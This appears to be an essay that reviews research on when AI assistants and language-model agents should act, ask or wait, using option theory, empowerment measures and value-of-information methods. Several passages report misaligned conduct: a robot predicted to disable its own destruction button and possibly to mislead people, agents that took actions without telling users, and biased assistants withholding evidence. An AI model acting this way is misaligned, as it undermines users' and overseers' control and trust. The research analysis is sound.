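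A person has low empowerment when anyone could have predicted their action, because a predictable action reveals little about the future. Someone typing boilerplate code is in this position, so the assistant types it for them and returns control when several continuations are plausible. The person gets routine help without waiting, and the assistant doesn't have to know what the program is for.

The method estimates what the person will do next rather than their final goal, and the assistant acts only if the estimated probability of that continuation exceeds a fixed threshold. This probability plays the same role as p in the illustrative rule, and the threshold is the level p must exceed, but the decision is much smaller.

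### How well Empower worked

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with language models acting as the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote a little more code. The threshold was about 80 percent. They compared the method with the same assistant models without extra training, some with a limit on suggestion length, and with versions trained on continuations of a fixed or random length. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

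| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, but the size of its gain depended heavily on the models. The 2-point difference in the fifth row could be due to chance.

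Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A correct program scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

where a token is a word or part of a word, and an incorrect program scores zero. A programmer who reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 tokens gets 0.82 for a correct program. Empower had the highest average on this measure too. With Gemma as the programmer and Llama as the assistant, it scored 0.150, compared with 0.057 for the best alternatives.

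They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem for up to 25 minutes alone and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used Empower, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
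| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that people accepted fewer suggestions from Empower in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They preferred Empower even though it probably wrote less of their code, seemingly because it interrupted them less and left them less to fix. More people also rated its suggestions as more relevant, but the difference could easily be chance. The study was small and measured how people used and liked the suggestions, not whether they finished sooner.

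In the human study, the researchers set the probability threshold at only about 6 percent because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. A threshold that low would be reckless for buying a nonrefundable ticket, but a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion after a glance. When wrong help does so little harm, the illustrative rule also allows an assistant to act on a weak guess.

However, the method cannot adjust the threshold to the stakes. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically in other applications. An assistant might correctly predict nine times out of ten that someone is about to delete a folder, but wrongly deleting it the tenth time could be a disaster. Unpredictable choices can also be trivial, such as the name of a variable, and an assistant that stops at every one would return control more often than the person wants.

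### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals they could achieve, instead of by the information in their actions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from a list of properties that it ought to have. A person's power is

log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals the person might have. C is the person's chance of achieving a goal, reduced by a factor γ for each step it takes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable outcomes. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth nothing.

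Because of γ, delay reduces the person's power. If γ is 0.99 and ζ is 2, delaying every goal by one step reduces it by 0.029 bits, so a delay of about 35 steps reduces it as much as halving the number of goals within reach.

Suppose an assistant can either achieve one of two goals now or wait for the person to choose between them. Acting now gives the person 0 bits by this measure. If the person will choose in 10 steps, waiting gives them 0.71 bits, so the assistant should wait. If they will take 40 steps, waiting gives them less than 0 bits, so the assistant should act. This assistant has a reason to stop waiting, unlike one that counts only options. But its decision doesn't depend on which goal is more likely. It would wait 30 steps even if the person had almost certainly chosen already.

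Heitzig and Potham conclude by suggesting a compromise in which the AI system starts out ignorant of the person's goals and learns about them. The sum over goals would then become an average weighted by how likely each goal is. In the example, acting now would score p and waiting ten steps would score 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the assistant should act if it is more than 82 percent confident. By changing how quickly the system learns, a designer could move it anywhere between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance based on inferred goals.

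**Menus.** An assistant that maximizes the original form of empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for mistakes, which become more common as a menu gets longer. If β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β and ζ both equal to 2, this is about six. The person would choose correctly 88 percent of the time from a menu of two, 60 percent from a menu of six and 40 percent from a menu of twelve. Going from two options to six adds enough choice to make up for the extra mistakes, but going from six to twelve doesn't.

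**Confirmation.** The same reasoning gives a limit on how often an assistant should ask someone to confirm an order. Suppose the person presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, each press takes one step and γ is 0.99. If the assistant obeys immediately, C is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, the person gives and confirms the right order 81 percent of the time, gives and confirms the wrong one 1 percent of the time, and has to start again in the other 18 percent. C is then the solution of

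C = 0.99² × (0.81 + 0.18C),

which is 0.964.

| Confirmations | C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.941 |

Asking for one confirmation is best, because further requests prevent few additional mistakes, take time, and give the person more chances to cancel a correct order by accident. For the same error rate and γ, the 2025 paper describes the best policy as asking back twice, but the 2026 formula gives one order and one confirmation. If the person were less patient, with a γ of 0.9, the assistant should obey at once.

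The evidence that such a system would behave well is still mostly theoretical. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot treated every open space as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. The 2026 paper analyzes simple situations mathematically and leaves larger tests to later work.

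Some of the predicted behavior is worrying. If the robot could enable or disable a button that destroys it, it would usually disable the button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the person. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected a pause to reduce the person's power too much. Heitzig and Potham also think the robot might mislead people about each other if that helped them achieve more goals. A system that protects people's options in general can therefore take away a particular option they care about, including the option to get rid of the system.

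The approach also depends on which goals the designer counts. If the designer lists two hotel rooms as different goals but doesn't distinguish traveling from staying at home, the assistant will protect the wrong choice. Even if the assistant doesn't infer a particular person's goals, the designer still needs a model of what people in general might want and how they behave when they want it.

### More caution when less certain

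Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI system should give priority to preserving a person's future choices when it is unsure of the person's preferences, or when those preferences conflict or keep changing. As it becomes more confident, it can do more to pursue its estimate of what is good for them.

This agrees with the illustrative rule about the effect of confidence, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for how much confidence is enough. The decision also depends on the cost of a mistake and on h. When h is 20 percent, an assistant that is 80 percent sure should buy the ticket if a mistake costs 5 but wait if it costs 20. If h is only 5 percent, the same assistant should buy even if a mistake costs 20.

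Kanwal and Tran's main concern is that the rule treats the person's goal as a fixed fact, like the oil under a field. People's preferences change over time, partly because of the technology they use, so evidence about what someone wants can go out of date. An assistant can also become more confident by changing the person instead of learning about them. If it keeps recommending events on Thursday night, the traveler may come to prefer the Thursday ticket, and the assistant's guess will be right because the assistant influenced the traveler.

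Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. They would also count a person's ability to change their mind among the options worth protecting. They leave open how to measure a shift and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right baseline for a tutoring system might be a human tutor, because a student's preferences are supposed to change.

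## Language-model agents choosing whether to ask, wait or act

An assistant that doesn't know which ticket a traveler wants can wait for the person's plans to become clearer, or ask. In the illustrative rule for an assistant, information arrived on its own, and the drawback of waiting for it was delay. Asking lets the assistant seek the information directly, but takes some of the user's attention.

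Four studies from 2026 examine the choice between asking, waiting and acting for language-model agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching, buying or editing files.

### The price of a question

Suppose a user asks for a quarterly report, and the assistant is 70 percent sure they mean calendar rather than fiscal quarters. The right report is worth 10 to the user, and the wrong one leaves them 5 worse off. If the assistant asks which they mean, they will answer correctly, but the attention this takes leaves them 1 worse off.

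1. If the assistant acts now, it should guess calendar quarters. This is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5.
2. If it asks, it will produce the right report whichever answer it gets, so acting after the answer is worth 10.
3. The value of information is the difference, 4.5.
4. After subtracting the price of the question, the assistant gains 3.5 by asking.

In general, let V(b) be the value of the best action when the assistant's beliefs are b. If the answer y to a question would change those beliefs to b_y, the question is worth

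Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b),

and the assistant should ask if this exceeds the price. In the example, the question is worth 15 times the chance that the guess is wrong, because a mistake costs the user 5 and deprives them of 10. The assistant should therefore ask if it is less than 93 percent confident. If a wrong report cost 100 instead of 5, it should ask below 99 percent.

Users can also give wrong answers. If 10 percent of their answers are wrong, an assistant that follows them produces the right report 90 percent of the time, which is worth 8.5, so asking is worth only 3. If the assistant is already 95 percent sure that the user means calendar quarters, asking is worth nothing, because even if the user answered "fiscal", calendar quarters would still be the more likely reading, at 68 percent, and the assistant would produce the same report.

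### Stakes and confidence thresholds

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each answer, it estimates how its probabilities would change and how good its best action would then be. It asks the most valuable question, and acts once no question's expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking.

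They tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two models from 2025, in four domains. The models had to identify one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, choose a flight for a user whose last five choices they had seen, and fill shopping requests that had details removed. Identifying the animal correctly was worth 1, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10.

The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores when each question carries a penalty of 0.05. The first column combines ten animal games with one diagnosis. Under the confidence threshold, the model keeps asking questions until its reported confidence in its answer is high enough.

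| Method | Animals and diagnosis | Flights | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.17 | **0.54** |
| Best fixed number of questions | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | **9.07** | **0.25** | 0.52 |

The comparison is demanding because Dong and colleagues chose the best number of questions and the best threshold after seeing the results. They report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count seems to treat small losses, such as the one in shopping, as ties.

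The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini on the animals and diagnoses, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05, but lost by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where it scored −0.96 and never asking scored zero. A model with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, since it can always choose not to ask. Gemini must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

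The best confidence threshold for Gemini was 90 percent when each question cost 0.01 and 50 percent when it cost 0.10. The stakes also matter. In a diagnosis game, a 90 percent threshold ended the questioning after nine questions, with the wrong disease. The value-of-information method estimated that another question was worth 0.70, far more than its cost of 0.05, and reached a different diagnosis after thirteen questions. In an animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, although the model was only 55 percent confident. The threshold rule asked nine more questions and made the same guess.

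The right threshold can also change during a task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model partway through. Suppose the stronger model is right 90 percent of the time, a wrong answer costs 10, handing over costs 1, and finishing alone would cost another 1 in computing. An agent that only compares handing over now with finishing alone should hand over if it is less than 90 percent confident of being right. But it could also continue for a while and hand over later if the work goes badly, so continuing can be right even at a lower confidence. At the last step, when no computing remains and the agent has nothing more to learn, the threshold is 80 percent.

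*OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that when a model decides how long to reason, even the best fixed confidence threshold can be arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule. A threshold is still the right form of rule in simple cases such as the urn game, where the best threshold depends on the price of a ball. The problem is using the same threshold when the stakes, prices or remaining time differ.

Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, which causes a different error. A question that isn't worth asking by itself can still be worth asking because it may make a further question worthwhile, as with drawing a ball in the urn game. An assistant that values each question separately can therefore stop asking too early.

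### Actions that the user can correct

If the user can reject a report and explain what was wrong, the assistant can also get information by acting. Suppose that needing a correction reduces the total value to the user from 10 to 8, and that the assistant then produces the right report. At 70 percent confidence, acting first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8, or 9.4, while asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should act. It needs to be only 50 percent confident to act, instead of the 93 percent it would need if its first report were final. A refund has the same effect for the widget factory.

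*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a method called REVOIR and tests it on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. Another language model played a user who knew which version the question was about. In one setting the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The penalty for messages was zero up to a word budget and rose beyond it.

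The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and answering without asking any questions scored 0.495.

| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Questions if correctable | Corrections | Grade if final | Grade if correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
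| Values any reduction in uncertainty, largest budget | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| Asks until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Decides by reasoning in words | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.541 | 0.568 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct the answer. The threshold rule, which ignores corrections, asked more than twice as many. REVOIR reduced the user's total effort, counting both questions and corrections, from 5.57 exchanges to 3.85 at the largest budget, but increased it from 1.94 to 2.24 at the smallest. The differences in grades are small, so REVOIR's main advantage here was that it did about as well with fewer questions.

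More reasoning did not replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to consider whether it needed to know more.

Another test of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as avoiding dairy milk, and the assistant's work was final. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of preferences for users in the examples and 56 percent for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 points.

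Real users may correct assistants less often than the simulated user did. Nine people read some of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user's verdict in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected.

Some agents respond to reversibility without a special method. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a test in which 13 agents could take a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one version of the task, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. But users can correct an action only if they know about it, and in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

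### Answers that arrive late

An agent that keeps working on a guess narrows its options, because each step makes changing course harder. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) express this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* as a limit on the value of a late answer. If C is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, the answer is worth at most 1 − C times its initial value. For example, an answer initially worth 10 is worth at most 4 once 60 percent of the work depends on a guess.

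To measure the loss, they removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agents' work. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on three kinds of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one of them. The missing information might be the goal, such as the required file format, or an input, such as where to find the data. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The column headings show when the agent received the missing information, as a percentage of the task's usual length.

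| Task | Missing | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Using software tools | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office work | Goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
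| Office work | Input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 19% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal at the 10 percent mark raised the success rate by 38 points. The gain fell to 10 points by the 30 percent mark and to zero by 90 percent. The value of learning the inputs declined more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of them by exploring.

According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. The code repair results contradict this, since even an answer at 90 percent raised success by 25 points when the goal was missing. In the body of the paper, Gulati and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp cutoff. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 65 combinations of model and task, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences, including the cases where a late answer did better than full information from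 the start.

In another 300 sessions, all on office tasks, the agents could decide whether to ask questions, and their instructions warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judged by the results of the tool tasks, these questions came too late to clarify a goal. But the timing of an answer made little difference in the office tasks, so these sessions don't show that the delay did much harm. Claude succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, even though GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier.

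The experiment measures the value of an answer at each point but does not account for the burden of asking. An agent that asks immediately may interrupt the user for something it could have found by itself.

### Searching before asking

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can look for the missing information before asking. The agent might be buying supplies for a manager who hasn't specified the latest acceptable delivery date. Earlier orders may contain the date, but the agent doesn't know whether they do. There are four costs:

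- each period of delay costs w
- each search costs c
- sending a question costs κ, for the interruption
- each answer costs η, for the person's time

The person is available in any period with probability a, so the average wait for an answer is 1/a periods. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work to do should search until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask. After asking, it should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

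q × (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds. A successful search saves the cost of the answer and the remaining wait, and the agent can then withdraw its question.

In the example, w and η are both 1, each search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The records have a 60 percent chance of containing the information, and if they do, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it.

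| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Ask now if the interruption costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.1 |

The last row is the easiest to check. Asking after five failures costs κ + 3, where the 3 is 1 for the answer plus 2 for the average wait. Searching once more costs 1.1, including a period of delay, and leaves a 97.8 percent chance that the agent will have to ask anyway. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if 2.2 percent of κ + 3 is more than 1.1, which means κ must be above about 46.

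If the interruption costs 8, the agent should ask after three failures. If it costs 1, the agent should ask at once, search while it waits, and stop searching after five failures. In this model, the number of failures has the same role as confidence in Wald's rule, and the threshold again depends on the cost of interrupting.

An agent that has other work to do can be right to ask sooner. Suppose one search would settle whether the records contain the information, the chance that they do is 50 percent, and an interruption costs 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, at an expected cost of 3.10 compared with 3.30 for asking first. If it also has one period of other work, the expected cost is 3.55 for asking first and 3.60 for searching first, because the agent can do the work while the person answers, but a search would delay it. Asking first raises the chance that the person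 has to answer a question from 50 to 75 percent, so asking few questions does not by itself show that an agent is well designed.

When several agents rely on one person for answers, answering one question also delays the others. Suppose purchase A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the information it needs in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, but its agent probably won't find what it needs there. The person should answer A's question first. If a third agent joins with a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B's question first, because A's agent will probably find the information itself and leave the person free to answer the third agent.

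Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates these delays by considering the tasks in pairs. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07 percent above the lowest possible. The policy cost 18 percent less than always asking and 29 percent less than searching once and then asking.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out simulated purchases, with four agents sharing one scripted person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11 percent compared with one that ignored the delays to other agents, though the saving varied widely over the ten sets of purchases. The model read the documents and chose suppliers without error, but the policy decided when to search or ask, so the experiment tests the policy rather than the model's judgment. The agents also couldn't act on a guess, so the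 experiment doesn't address when an uncertain agent should stop asking and act.

### Acting too early and waiting too long

These experiments support three predictions of option theory: information is worth more when mistakes do more harm, less when the user can undo them, and less when it arrives after much of the work is done. But Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. built the first two predictions into their methods. Their results show that calculating the value of information can help an agent, but they don't show that language models do this unaided.

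Models left to themselves often act too early. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of a task with a row of x's and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81 percent of its responses in a household simulation, 37 percent in a science simulation and 95 percent in an online shop. Asking would have been valuable in all three settings because the model no longer had its instructions.

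There is less evidence on whether agents wait too long. The closest test, *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions, with no user waiting for the result. The model could accept a sample, reject it or continue working on it, but there was never enough time left for more work to help. Accepting a good sample was worth 1 and accepting a bad one was worth −1. When the model answered without reasoning first, its choices were worth 0.268 less on average than the best ones, and 0.189 of that loss came from continuing when it should have accepted. With reasoning, the total loss fell to 0.057. The instructions gave the time limits without stating that the decision was final, so the model erred partly because it failed to notice the deadline.

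None of the four main studies tests whether a model waits too long when delay harms the user. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize questions but not the time until the user replies. Gulati and colleagues deliver the answers on a fixed schedule, and Wang and colleagues penalize delay but don't let the model decide when to ask. All four also leave out the chance that the opportunity will disappear and the chance that new information will arrive without the model asking, which determines whether waiting is a good alternative to asking. Gulati and colleagues set no penalty for using the user's attention, and the other three studies assume a penalty instead of measuring it.

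To test this directly, experimenters could assign an agent to buy a ticket while the traveler is in a meeting, then vary how fast the fare rises, how soon the missing information is likely to appear on the traveler's calendar, and how disruptive an interruption would be. If the agent waited equally long regardless of how the fare changed, it would be making a more extreme version of the students' mistake in the urn game, where they adjusted too little to the price of a ball.

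## Where the comparison with investment breaks down

The rules for exercising an option assume that the decision-maker owns the option, knows what it is worth and affects nobody else. An assistant may meet none of these conditions. A firm that builds a factory too early loses its own money, but when an assistant buys the wrong ticket, the traveler bears the loss.

### Advisers who prefer to act early or late

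In firms, the person who decides when to act is also often not the person with the best information. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, model an executive who must choose when to exercise an option and relies on a better-informed adviser who would prefer a different date. The adviser can make recommendations but can't prove anything. A product manager who wants to run a larger business may favor launching too soon, and a plant manager who would have to move house if a failing plant closed may favor closing it too late.

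In a version of their simplest example, the best date to launch a product is equally likely to be any time between 12 and 24 months from now. Only the adviser knows the date. The executive's loss is the square of the gap between the actual launch date and the best one.

Suppose the adviser would like to launch 1.5 months after the best date, and so stays silent until then before recommending a launch. The executive can tell that the best date has passed but can't go back to it, so the best response is to launch at once. Since the executive will follow the recommendation, the adviser has no reason to distort it. The only safeguard the executive needs is to launch at month 22.5 if the adviser still hasn't spoken. By then the best date must lie between months 21 and 24, and 22.5 is the midpoint.

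Now suppose the adviser would like to launch 1.5 months early. If the adviser recommends a launch 1.5 months before the best date, the executive will work out what the adviser is doing and wait another 1.5 months. The adviser therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the recommendations become less informative. All that the adviser can credibly convey is whether the best date is before or after month 21. (The paper puts the dividing line at month 15, but that is the line for an adviser who favors delay and can speak only once.)

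The table shows the executive's typical error in months, calculated as the square root of the average loss.

| Who decides | Adviser favors delay | Adviser favors haste |
|---|---|---|
| Executive, without advice | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Executive, after one conversation at the start | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Executive, with advice at any time | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Adviser, without limits | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adviser, within limits | 1.4 | 1.4 |

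An executive whose adviser favors delay can keep the decision. If the adviser favors haste, the executive does better to hand the decision to the adviser, ideally after keeping it until month 13.5. Giving the adviser unlimited control is worthwhile only if the bias is small, because an adviser who wanted to launch more than 3.5 months early would do more harm than an executive acting without advice.

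Whether an AI assistant is biased toward acting early or toward delay probably depends on its training. Rewarding it for finishing tasks would tend to make it act early, while rewarding it for keeping options open would tend to make it delay. A traveler whose assistant tends to delay should therefore make the decision themselves and set a deadline. If the assistant tends to rush, the traveler could let it buy the ticket, but only after a certain date.

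It also helps if the traveler sometimes checks the facts independently. Grenadier and colleagues show that when the executive might discover the truth anyway, an adviser who favors delay will speak sooner, because staying silent is less likely to delay the decision.

The model assumes that the adviser knows the right date. An assistant may know more than the traveler about fares and seats, but the traveler usually knows more about the purpose of the trip. The results therefore apply to questions about facts. On questions about goals, the assistant is the less informed party, like the executive in the model. A designer may also be able to reduce an assistant's bias by retraining it, which the executive cannot do with the adviser. In the model, simple bonus payments never fully remove the adviser's bias.

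### Advisers who can produce evidence

The conclusions change if the adviser can run tests and must disclose the results. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) gives the example of a drug company that runs safety trials while a regulator considers a recall.

Suppose the regulator must recall a drug today or leave it on the market permanently. A recall is worth 10 if the drug is harmful and −10 if it is safe. The regulator is 70 percent sure that the drug is harmful, so a recall is worth 4. The company can design a trial that has a 40 percent chance of proving harm and otherwise lowers the regulator's confidence to 50 percent. At 50 percent a recall is worth nothing, and in the model the regulator leaves the drug on the market. The trial reduces the chance of a recall from 100 to 40 percent, but the regulator's expected payoff is still 4.

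When there are many periods and the conflict of interest is large, the company releases just enough evidence in each period to stop the regulator from acting, which Orlov and colleagues call pipetting. If the conflict is small, the company waits until its own preferred date and then reveals everything, and the regulator benefits from having waited.

The company might prefer to promise a conclusive trial later in return for more time, but when the conflict is large, the regulator has no reason to believe the promise. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds, in a different model, that someone who mildly enjoys delay can do as well without binding promises as with them. But simply telling the decision-maker to keep waiting may not be enough.

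An adviser who favors early action discloses all evidence immediately. If the adviser held some back, the decision-maker would wait for it, knowing that the adviser would be tempted to release it soon to speed up a good project. Holding evidence back therefore only causes delay. In some cases the adviser would be better off having no evidence to give.

A bare recommendation from an assistant that favors haste is thus unreliable, but the assistant can still provide good evidence. If it recommends buying now, the traveler can ask to see the fare history or the number of seats left. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long series of inconclusive tests as a warning sign that an assistant favors delay.

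### Flawed evidence about goals

A firm can learn much of what it needs from markets. Rents on similar buildings indicate the payout rate, and traded option prices indicate volatility. But no market price indicates whether a traveler wants to arrive on Thursday.

Like the urn player, an assistant can calculate without a price, using only payoffs and probabilities, but it has to estimate those probabilities from what people say and do.

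*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two kinds of evidence. In the study, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw a person's choices and another saw the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The participants' earnings could depend on the predictions, so they had reason to write useful instructions.

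| What the model knew about the person | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. The fourth row suggests that written instructions can work well but that people have trouble writing them. Past choices were the better guide for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Leaving out ties, 56 percent of people correctly picked the guide that was more accurate for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

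Choices improved the model's predictions by 3 points more than instructions did, but neither helped much. The model could predict 65 percent of choices without knowing anything about the person, and the best evidence raised that by only 9 points. Some of the remaining errors may reflect people's inconsistency, and lotteries are a narrow test of what people want.

An assistant that overestimates the quality of such evidence will act too early even if it follows a sound rule. Take the illustrative rule, with right help worth 10, wrong help costing 20, delay costing 1 per period and a 20 percent chance each period that the goal becomes clear. The assistant should act above 83 percent confidence. Suppose it is right 74 percent of the time but reports 90 percent confidence. (The 90 percent is invented, as the experiment didn't measure the model's confidence.)

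| Plan | Value the assistant calculates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 7 | 2.2 |
| Ask, if a question costs 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait until the goal is clear | 5 | 5 |

The assistant acts, although this is the worst of the three plans. Its overconfidence also makes it less likely to discover its mistake, because asking a question seems less valuable when it thinks it already knows the answer. Raising the threshold to 91 percent would prevent this mistake, but an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time would then wait when it should act.

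A better remedy is to replace the assistant's reported confidence with its track record. If the assistant was right in 74 of the last 100 cases when it reported 90 percent confidence, it should use 74 percent in the calculation. This works for frequent decisions such as travel bookings. For rare ones, such as selling a house, there will be no such record, and a record from small purchases may not carry over.

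### The value of having a choice

In option theory, a choice has value only for what its holder might do with it. If a traveler is certain to fly on Thursday, being able to fly on Friday is worth nothing. Writers on freedom of choice dispute this. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compares a person fasting with one starving. They eat equally little, but the person fasting could have eaten, and Sen argues that having that choice matters in itself.

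In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that a few simple assumptions lead to ranking sets of options only by how many options they contain. Amartya Sen objected that three terrible options don't offer as much freedom as three good ones. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future, has the same weakness in its original form. When the agent can reliably reach every outcome, empowerment depends only on the number of outcomes, regardless of how good they are.

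A defender of option theory can reply that this value is another cost of exercise. Suppose a landowner values the freedom to decide what to do with an empty site at $0.40 a year. At a 4 percent interest rate, losing that freedom forever costs $10. If building costs $100 and β is 2, the landowner should treat the cost as $110, which raises the trigger from $200 to $220.

The same adjustment applies to an assistant. If keeping the choice open is worth 0.4 per period to the traveler, the net loss from waiting a period falls from 1 to 0.6, and the confidence the assistant needs before acting rises from 83 to 90 percent. The adjustment should exclude any pleasure in flexibility that comes from not knowing what one will want later, because the option's value already includes it.

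The reply is less convincing when people value making the choice themselves. A traveler gives up Friday whether they or the assistant choose Thursday, but may mind only if the assistant chooses. The designer would therefore have to subtract this loss only when the assistant decides. If making the choice personally is worth 2 to the traveler and a question costs 1, the assistant should ask even when it is certain of the answer. A firm's option has no equivalent loss, because a factory is worth the same whoever decided to build it. Some people may also regard a decision as theirs by right and refuse to put any price on losing it.

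### Other people's options

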